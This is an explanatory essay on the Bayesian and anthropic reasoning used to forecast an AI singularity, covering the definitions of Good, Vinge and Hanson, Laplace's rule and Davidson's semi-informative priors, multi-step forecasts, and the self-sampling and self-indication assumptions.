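# Anthropic Reasoning and the Limits of Bayesian Probability in Forecasts of an AI Singularity

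## What a singularity forecast asks, and what Bayes' theorem needs

A technological singularity is a change in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own improvement, or economic growth generally, so much that it transforms the world. Forecasts of such a change go back to the 1960s. Forecasters usually express their belief about whether and when it will happen as a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. They revise that number using Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far evidence should move a belief.

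A second body of argument starts from the forecaster's own situation. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist, and that we live now and not at some other time. Its users reach opposite conclusions about the future from the same facts, depending on which rule they adopt. (The word "anthropic" here refers to observers. It has nothing to do with Anthropic, the AI company.)

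Critics of both methods object that questions about a singularity lack what the mathematics requires. The strength of this objection depends partly on which of at least three meanings of "singularity" is used.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest of them comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then paying many times more for one that matched a baby, and a little more for "the baby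 Newton". He then imagined teaching the machine how it was built and asking it for a larger and more economical design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. It explodes only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9 others, a first improvement leads to a total of ten and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs faster chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because it requires building factories.

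The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge instead defined the singularity as an event whose aftermath people cannot foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The trigger is the creation of intelligence greater than human. Vinge thought a runaway like Good's was the likely course, but did not make it part of the definition. He also allowed four routes to the singularity, only some of which are AI: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

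For the economist Robin Hanson, a singularity is a jump in the rate of economic growth, and there have already been at least two. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. Hanson wrote that another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The cause would be machines that can substitute for human labour, which earns about two thirds of income in rich countries. Manufacturers can make these machines far faster than parents can raise children, and the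 cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows. Growth then draws still more resources into improving computers.

These are different propositions, and each could come true without the others. Hanson's jump doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Machines that only matched people at most important mental tasks would be enough, because they are cheap to copy. An intelligence explosion in software could also leave economic growth unchanged for a long time if factories, power stations and clinical trials still took as long as they do today. Vinge's event could happen without either if a few people became much cleverer through implants or drugs and the process stopped there. Hanson also forecasts wages, interest rates and rents after the jump, which would be impossible if the jump were also a singularity in Vinge's sense.

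Yudkowsky made a related point about a similar trio, which keeps Good's and Vinge's ideas but replaces Hanson's growth jump with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "accelerating change". The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. Someone who extends the historical curve of computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that what happens after that arrival is predictable and that progress continues at its old pace. Vinge's strong claim contradicts the first assumption, and Good's contradicts the second. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closest to Kurzweil's idea.

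The choice of meaning can matter more than any evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives Good's, Vinge's and Hanson's events a credence of 30% each. Depending on how much the events overlap, the probability that at least one happens is between 30% and 90%, and the probability that all three happen is between 0 and 30%. "The probability of the singularity" could be any of these numbers.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

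In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is one step below full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any area the company measured. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models had been gaining on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, chiefly as an assistant to human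 researchers, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures bear only on the early stages of a singularity in Good's sense. Nearly doubling the rate of progress under human direction is a speed-up, but an explosion would require the rate to keep rising as machines took over the direction. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. None of this evidence measures world output, where Hanson's jump would have to appear.

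### Bayes' theorem in odds form

How much should a finding like METR's move a forecast? Bayes' theorem answers in terms of three quantities. The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, one part for the hypothesis and nine against. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the theorem reads:

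P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% credence in H, the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion will begin before 2040. Then a report comes out that AI research has sped up sharply. The forecaster judges that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false, so the evidence is three times as probable if H is true. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by three gives posterior odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

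Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imagined histories, 100 contain the explosion, and 60 of those also contain the report. The report also appears in 180 of the other 900. So of the 240 histories with the report, 60, or 25%, contain the explosion. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters here, so likelihoods of 6% and 2% would also give 25%.

### What an update requires

Bayes' theorem is easy to compute, but the result is meaningful only if the forecaster has a complete list of hypotheses, a prior and a likelihood for each one, and knowledge of the process that selected the evidence. Other people also need to be able to check outcomes before they can trust the result.

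In the example, H is either true or false, but "false" covers many different futures, and the 20% is an average over them. Suppose the forecaster's 90% against H consists of 60% for a future in which AI research stalls and 30% for one in which AI keeps improving quickly but never explodes. If the report has a 10% chance of appearing in the first and a 40% chance in the second, the weighted average is 20%. If the forecaster forgets the second future and compares the explosion only with a stall, the odds start at 10 to 60, the evidence favours the explosion by 6 to 1, and the posterior is 50%, double the earlier answer. A forecast of when the event will come needs an even longer list of hypotheses, with one for each period and one for "never".

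Bayes' theorem does not restrict where the prior comes from, and different priors lead to very different results. The same threefold evidence that raises a prior of 10% to 25% raises 1% to about 3%, 50% to 75%, and 90% to about 96%. No evidence can change a prior of exactly 0 or 100%. Good was a Bayesian as well as a theorist of machines. According to an article in Gizmodo, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn from evidence.

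The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people shortened their forecasts sharply after reading METR's report, while his own changed little because he had already made his large revisions. Under Bayes' theorem, a small change is correct for someone who has already counted much of the same information. A forecaster who starts at 10% and treats the report and the press coverage of it as separate pieces of evidence triples the odds twice, reaching 50% instead of the correct 25%.

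Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood for the rival hypotheses as well as for the favoured one. Enthusiasts and sceptics alike tend to ask only whether the evidence is what they would expect if they were right. Vinge did better by considering both cases. If a singularity was coming, he wrote, automation should reach higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas should spread ever faster. If it was not, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. He attached no probabilities to either description, and they are hard to estimate. One would expect research speed to double at the start of an intelligence explosion, but also if AI assistants gave researchers a single large boost that then ran into diminishing returns. We have no record of past intelligence explosions from which to estimate how much more probable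 the doubling is in the first case than in the second.

A forecaster who judges the likelihoods well can still go wrong by misunderstanding how the evidence was selected. In the example, suppose that a company tracks ten independent indicators of research speed. Each has a 60% chance of showing a sharp acceleration if H is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The company publishes one that shows an acceleration. A reader who thinks this is the only indicator multiplies the odds of H by three and reaches a probability of 25%. But the chance that at least one of the ten shows an acceleration is nearly 100% if H is true and about 89% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.12 and the posterior is 11%, so the published result, though accurate, is very weak evidence for H.

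Selection can also work in the other direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. A reader who knows this has some reason to revise upward. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, which helps, but outsiders still have to rely on its judgment for the size of the effect.

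A public forecast must be checkable against outcomes, and this is easier for some of the three meanings of "singularity" than for others. Hanson's jump would show up in economic statistics. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and because he had defined the machine, it was clear in 2000 that no one had. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. If "singularity" means the point where prediction itself fails, it is less clear what anyone could measure to establish that it had happened. Also, no single outcome can prove a credence of 25% wrong. Weather forecasters earn trust when rain falls on about a quarter of the many days to which they gave a 25% chance. There is no such series of singularities, so we have to rely on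 the record of forecasts on smaller questions about AI.

### Observation selection effects

In the example of the ten indicators, a company selected the evidence, but the observer's own presence can also affect which evidence is observed. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives an everyday case in *Observer selection effects*. A shop has two queues, one twice as slow as the other, and a customer picks between them at random on each visit. Half the visits go to the slow queue, but the customer waits twice as long there and so spends two thirds of all waiting time in it. A customer who always feels stuck in the slower queue is therefore right at most moments of waiting. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure. The prior odds are 1 to 1, and a randomly chosen moment of waiting is twice as likely to come from a slow visit as from a fast one, so the posterior probability of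 being in the slow queue is two thirds.

Sandberg says an observation selection effect exists when some property of a thing correlates with the existence of an observer to see it. His best-known example of the wider problem of biased samples comes from the Second World War. Engineers wanted to armour aircraft where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

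The human species is somewhat like the returning planes. People can find themselves only on a planet where intelligent life evolved and no catastrophe has yet wiped it out. They would see such a history whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never, and whether catastrophes are rare or common. Sandberg calls attempts to detect and correct for such effects anthropic reasoning. The term comes from the anthropic principle, which in its simplest form holds that the laws of physics and the conditions we observe must allow intelligent observers to exist.

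The correction is uncontroversial for queues and aircraft because someone can count the minutes or look up how many planes took off, but nobody has a list of the planets on which intelligence failed to evolve. One response is to treat our existence as equally probable on every hypothesis that allows for some observers. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and our existence doesn't favor any of these hypotheses over the others. Another response is to treat our existence as more probable if there are many observers than if there are few. Philosophers have made these two intuitions precise as the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, and what our existence is evidence for depends on which one we use.

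## Priors and likelihoods for an event that has never happened

Forecasters use both assumptions to revise a forecast they already hold, so they still need a prior. For most events, a prior comes from counting. An insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down next year from how many burned down in earlier years. Nobody can do this for an intelligence explosion, because there has never been one, and two past jumps in economic growth are too few to give a reliable rate.

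Many forecasters therefore ask the narrower question of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. AGI is not itself a singularity in any of the three senses, but cheap AGI would supply the substitute for human labour that Hanson's growth jump requires, and AGI that could do an AI researcher's job could start the loop that Good described. Nobody has built AGI either, despite years of trying, so using the raw frequency of success as its probability would make AGI impossible.

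### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same difficulty with an event that had happened every time. He considered how strongly someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days should expect it to rise tomorrow. Using the raw frequency would give a probability of 100% after only three sunrises, which is far too high. Laplace instead assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, q, and that before the first trial all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally credible. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of another sunrise.

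For AGI, count each year of research as a trial. If we knew q, the chance of N failures in a row would be (1 − q)^N. The average of this over all values of q is 1/(N + 1), and one can see why without calculus. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each year, and call the year a success if its number falls below q. Since q is also a random number between 0 and 1, N failures mean that q is the lowest of N + 1 random numbers, and each of them has the same chance of being the lowest. By the same reasoning, the chance of N + m failures is 1/(N + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance of N failures gives the chance that the next m years fail too:

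P(m more failures given N failures) = (N + 1) / (N + m + 1)

The chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + m + 1), or 1/(N + 2) for the next year alone.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) starts the count in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2021 there had been 65 failures, so the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/67, or 1.5%. Over fifteen years it was 15/81, or 18.5%. It would reach 50% after 66 years, because under Laplace's rule any wait has about an even chance of lasting as long again. (The philosopher Toby Ord has used a prior of this kind for a different question, whether we live at an unusually influential time.)

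### A lower starting point

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calculates that before any failures were on record, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The ten-year chance is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

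The choice of time unit matters less as failures accumulate. By 2021, counting in months instead of years raises the fifteen-year forecast only from 18.5% to 18.7%. The excess optimism lasts longer. Under Laplace's rule, the record of failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year, but we also know that ambitious research projects usually take a long time. Davidson compares the mistake to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for about another month.

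His remedy was to choose the chance of success in the first trial directly. Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first trial. Suppose we put in one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures instead. The first-trial probability is then 1/300, and real failures add to the imaginary ones. Writing p for the first-trial probability, the chance of success within m years, after N failures, becomes:

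m / (1/p + N + m − 1)

With p = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule again. With p = 1/300, N = 65 and m = 15 it is 15/379, or about 4%.

The forecaster must also choose the number of imaginary successes, which determines how quickly failures lower the forecast. After 100 failures, an initial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 with one imaginary success, to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the fall to 1/1,100 much too large and the fall to 1/110 much too small, and used one imaginary success for most of his calculations.

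A lower p also makes past failure matter less. Under Laplace's rule, 65 failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/67, but if it starts at 1/300, they cut it only to 1/365. In this model, decades of failed attempts to build AGI cannot alone bring the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, though sceptics often cite them as evidence that it can't be near. Anyone who goes lower must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

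### Choosing a comparison class

The forecast now depends mainly on p. Davidson estimated it from comparison classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to AGI to supply a base rate. The table shows the four he used and the chance of AGI by 2036 that each would have implied in 2020, after 64 failures.

| Comparison class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | at least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | at least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
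| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

The estimates for ambitious technologies draw on eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years. This list leaves out the fields that failed, and Davidson tried to allow for this in his cautious estimate. The limit from technologies under development guards against absurdly high estimates. In 2020, researchers were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform the world, and if each had a high chance of success, we should expect several such transformations in a decade. The limit from past transformations assumes that only two have occurred. The figure for mathematics comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts of how long notable conjectures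 remain open. It has the best data of the four, but Davidson thought it the least informative because he doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

Davidson chose a range for p of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. His reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably make p much lower. Another was the time between the idea for a technology and its realisation, such as the time from the ancient Greeks' idea of flight to the Wright brothers. Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure what probabilities these would give.

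This is the comparison class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in Bayes' theorem picks out the right one. An insurer faces the same problem with a customer who smokes and also runs marathons, but can at least look for data on marathon runners who smoke. With AGI, a class narrow enough to be clearly relevant has no members, and a class with plenty of members is of doubtful relevance. Averaging over several classes requires weights, which are also a matter of judgment. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe.)

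### The start date, the unit and the result

The forecast also depends on the year from which failures are counted. Under Laplace's rule, starting in 1800 gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, while starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 43%. The start date matters much less with p = 1/300. Starting in 2000 then gives 4.8%, starting in 1956 gives 4.2%, and starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but this gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones. When the Open Philanthropy report weights each year by the pace of economic or technological progress, the chance rises to about 3%.

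The definition of a trial makes more difference. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total research effort on AI to date, the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3% for all American research, so trials were therefore happening unusually fast. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to build a single AI system, the estimate rises to 15%. This figure depends on how much developers would spend on their largest system by 2036, which Davidson put at between $100 million and $100 billion.

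Davidson's overall forecast mixed these versions. He gave 30% weight to each of the three units and 10% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and said he had set these weights by intuition. He then used Bayes' theorem to update them on the failure to build AGI by 2020. The update works the same way for rival values of p. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% on the first value, 61% on the second and 94% on the third, so the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%. The update thus shifts weight away from values that made early success more likely.

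The result, in March 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems could do, so that people could use the result as a starting point and add such evidence themselves. The estimate therefore falls with each year that passes without AGI, however much AI improves. He calculated that no AGI by 2025 would cut the 8% to 4.6%. In the simplest version, with years as trials and p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%, in 2020, and with no AGI by the end of 2026 it is 10/379, or 2.6%. It fell by more than a third over the same six years in which AI went from GPT-3, the largest system Davidson considered, to leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. To account for that progress, a forecaster has to supply likelihoods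 for it.

### What the reviewers objected to

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joe Halpern, and Hanson reviewed the full report. One reviewer objected that the decimal place in the draft's final figure of 7.3% made the vague inputs look more exact than they were. In the published version, Davidson rounds the figure to 8% and says he doesn't consider more than one significant figure meaningful.

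One reviewer raised a deeper objection to using a single probability at all. We would give heads a probability of one half both for a coin we know is fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, though we know much more about the first coin. The reviewer wanted to use a set of weighted priors without averaging them into one.

Maximising expected value and limiting the worst regret can lead to different decisions. Suppose that four of five equally weighted priors imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Funding safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, and not funding it is worth 1 either way. Funding is worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value does not fund the research. But someone who funds it will regret it by 1 at most, while someone who doesn't may regret it by 2, so a person who wants to limit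 the worst regret does fund it.

The same reviewer worried about factors nobody had thought of and probabilities that change over time. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Still, the reviewer thought the estimate was probably as reasonable as any other, if one had to give a single number.

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticising mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, because readers must dig for those assumptions before they can use the conclusions. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the central assumption, arguing that a "first trial" at AGI is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a device for producing a range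 of waiting times, and he expects that other devices with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

Tom Davidson discussed a related problem with Hájek and Strasser, which is that the trials are unrealistic because nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when so much other work had to be done first. His Open Philanthropy report therefore includes models in which researchers must complete several tasks. If the chance of success in the first hundred years is kept the same, these models give a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036, instead of 4%. The results are similar because the models include no assumption about how many tasks were left in 2020.

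Suppose we knew that three tasks were left, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of completion by 2036. The chance of completing all three by then would be 0.8% if they were independent, but 20% if they were so closely linked that one breakthrough would complete them all. The two results differ only because of the assumption about dependence.

### Seven milestones and ten steps

Dependence matters just as much when forecasters combine pieces of evidence. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, set out to replace opinions about the singularity with an objective measure. They listed nine abilities that they associated with general intelligence, including learning, creativity, reasoning and the initiative to find interesting problems, and started each at 50%. They then updated on seven milestones:

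- Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov
- a DeepMind program that taught itself the video game Breakout
- AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol
- AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo
- Libratus, which beat four professional poker players
- a computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra
- Watson's win on the quiz show Jeopardy!

By the end, six abilities were above 92%, two had stayed at 50% for lack of evidence, and one had reached 60%. The paper gives the plain average of the nine, 83%, as the probability that AGI will be achieved, but doesn't say by when.

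The calculation multiplies the odds once for each milestone, as if the milestones were independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. For learning, Breakout multiplies the odds by 9, AlphaGo by 5.7 and AlphaZero by 19, which gives 970 to 1, or 99.9%. But all three systems came from one company and used related methods. Someone who had seen the first two should have been less surprised by AlphaZero, whether or not machines can learn as generally as people do. Counting the three as one piece of evidence, and keeping only the strongest ratio, gives 19 to 1, or 95%, which leaves about fifty times as much doubt. Lara and colleagues recognized this problem for board games in general and counted only Deep Blue, but they chose to count AlphaGo and AlphaZero separately.

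Every likelihood ratio in the published results fits a pair of probabilities that add up to 100%, such as 75% and 25% or 80% and 20%. This pattern would result from assuming that a milestone with an 80% chance if the hypothesis is true has a 20% chance if it is false. Bayes' theorem doesn't require the two probabilities to add up to 100%. A chess program might have had an 80% chance of beating Kasparov whether or not machines can ever be generally intelligent, in which case its victory would not be evidence either way. Under the 80-to-20 assumption, the victory would instead multiply the odds of the hypothesis by four.

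The final average rests on another unstated assumption about dependence. If AGI needs all nine abilities, its probability can't be higher than that of the least likely one, which is 50%. If the abilities are independent, its probability is the product of the nine figures, about 14%. So 83% can be the expected share of the abilities that machines will achieve, but not the probability that machines will achieve all of them.

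In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) identified the steps needed for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
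| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip production and electric power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

This multiplication is valid even when the events are dependent, because the probability that both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The hard part is estimating that conditional probability as if one already knew the first event had happened.

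Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, or hard, with a 30% chance at each. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten such chances gives 0.6%. But success at the first step is evidence that AGI is easy. It raises the probability of the easy case to 75%, which makes the chance of success at the second step 75% too. After nine successes, the chance of the tenth is almost 90%. The correct joint probability is about 17%, nearly thirty times the figure obtained by treating the steps as independent.

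Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this trap and said they had avoided it. They raised their estimate for chips and power because a world on its way to AGI would build factories and power stations faster. They also judged regulation and war more likely in such a world, since workers would fear for their jobs and rival countries for their security. This second adjustment also accounts for dependence between the steps, but it lowers the final probability. They also argued that their steps were general enough to cover any route to AGI. Readers cannot easily check whether they raised the later estimates enough, because the paper gives only the final numbers and a summary of the reasons.

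The running-cost step lowers the total most, and it depends on a disputed quantity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and concluded that current hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than needed. Davidson used a colleague's median estimate of 10^15, which would eliminate the shortfall. Even so, raising this step from 16% to 80% would bring the total only to 2%. For the total to reach 10%, the geometric mean of the ten steps would have to rise from 58% to about 80%.

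Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% is also low because their definition is strict. It requires large numbers of robots and AI cheap enough to replace most workers, and an intelligence explosion in software would need neither. They gave the first two steps, the algorithms and fast learning, a joint probability of 24%. Their estimate is therefore compatible with a much higher probability for a singularity in Good's sense.

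The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the 83% has no date and the 0.4% has a deadline and a price limit. But adding a milestone to Lara and colleagues' method raises the probability, while adding a step that is not already certain to a chain lowers it. Unless forecasters account for dependence, they can raise or lower the estimate just by making the list longer.

### How wide a range is reasonable

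In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen estimated the range of probabilities that a reasonable person could assign to a Singularity by dividing it into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years, those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. He allowed between 10% and 90% for the first step, the same for the second given the first, and between 20% and 90% for the third given the second. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range from 0.2% to just over 70%. For a more moderate person, he narrowed the limits and got roughly 1% to 50%.

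Nielsen set these limits because giving a very high or very low probability implies a deep understanding of the question. Nobody understands thought well enough to be 99% sure that machines will match it within a century, or 99% sure that they won't. He also cited research on overconfidence, including an experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word got it wrong a fifth of the time. He concluded that even an extreme sceptic should give the singularity about a one in 500 chance, and that one can't dismiss it without a carefully argued reason.

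One commenter objected that the same reasoning would give a respectable probability to any outlandish claim we know little about, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen answered that we often know more than we think. Spacecraft bound for Saturn have such tight weight limits that engineers would notice a smuggled teapot, so we can assign a tiny probability to a teapot orbiting Saturn. Nielsen's limits on probability apply only where we lack such knowledge.

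Another commenter pointed out that the range depends on the number of steps. Between the second and third steps, one could insert the condition that the superintelligent machines care about the physical world at all, which divides one step into two. If each of these may have a probability between 20% and 90%, as the original step did, the two together may have one between 4% and 81%, and the overall range becomes 0.04% to 66%. Nielsen replied that dividing a step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the parts must multiply to that of the whole. That is true of the probabilities, but someone who applies the same limits to every step still gets a different range each time a step is divided. With ten steps and an upper limit of 90% for each, no reasonable person could give the singularity a probability above 35%, even if nothing about AI had changed.

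## Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The futures that could follow a singularity differ enormously in how many people or other minds will ever live. Whether our own existence is a reason to favour the more populous ones depends on whether we adopt the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA). The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both assumptions and examined them in *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

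### The definitions

SSA tells you to reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The class might be all humans ever born, or all intelligent beings anywhere. Someone who follows SSA starts from ordinary physical grounds for believing one thing or another about the world, as Häggström's *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) explains, and then updates on finding themselves in a particular body at a particular place and time. Suppose that hypothesis H implies n observers in the reference class, and that d of them fit everything you know about yourself. SSA sets the likelihood at:

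P(what you know about yourself given H) = d / n

SIA tells you to treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom's original wording asks you only to favour such hypotheses. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, make the boost proportional to the number of observers:

P(H given that you exist) is proportional to P(H) × n

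This formula doesn't give the probability of being any particular one of the n observers, so people who accept SIA usually apply the fraction d/n as well. The weight of a hypothesis is then P(H) × n × d/n, which simplifies to P(H) × d. Philosophers often call this combination SIA, and use "SSA" for the sampling rule without the factor of n.

### A coin that creates people

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates 10 people, and on tails it creates 1,000. It puts each person in a separate room and numbers the rooms from 1 upwards. Everyone knows the set-up. You wake up in one of the rooms and can't yet see its number. How probable is heads?

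Everyone the machine created fits what you know about yourself, so the likelihood under SSA is 1 on both heads (10/10) and tails (1,000/1,000). Your credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2. Under SIA, the odds of heads are 10 to 1,000, so your credence in heads is about 1%.

Then you see that the number on the wall is one of the first ten. The probability of this is 10/10 given heads and 10/1,000 given tails, so the evidence favours heads by 100 to 1. Someone who follows SSA started at even odds and now gives heads a probability of about 99%, while someone who follows SIA started at odds of 1 to 100 on heads and now gives it 1/2.

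SSA looks sensible before you see the number, because the coin is fair and somebody was going to wake up however it landed. It looks odd afterwards, because the first ten people exist and see the same things however the coin lands. The machine could create those ten first and toss the coin later to decide whether to add 990 more. With the same reference class, SSA would still make you 99% sure that the untossed fair coin will land heads.

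SIA has the opposite problem. It makes you 99% sure of tails when your only evidence is that you exist. Once you learn that you are among the first ten, it gives tails a probability of 50%, the ordinary answer for a fair coin.

Answering 1/2 both times would violate Bayes' theorem. A number above ten would prove that the coin landed tails, so your credence in heads before you look must equal your chance of finding a low number multiplied by your credence in heads after finding one. Under SSA this is 50.5% times 99%, and under SIA it is 2% times 50%. You could answer 1/2 both times only if you were certain before looking that you would find a low number.

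If the experiment is repeated 1,000 times, about 500 runs land heads and create 5,000 people in all, while the other 500 land tails and create 500,000. Half the runs land heads, which matches the probability of heads under SSA, but only about 1% of the people are in those runs, which matches the probability under SIA. If everyone bet on tails on waking, about 99% would win. Supporters of the two rules disagree about whether to average over runs or over people when the experiment happens only once.

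### Who belongs in the reference class

So far, the only observers have been the people the machine created. Now suppose there are also people elsewhere who exist whichever way the coin lands. They don't affect the coin or the rooms, and you know you are not one of them. The table shows the probability of heads under SSA if the reference class includes them.

| Reference class | Heads, before you see the number | Heads, after you see a low number |
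|---|---|---|
| Only the people the machine created | 50% | 99% |
| Those people and 1,000 others | 1.9% | 66% |
| Those people and 100,000 others | 1.0% | 50.2% |

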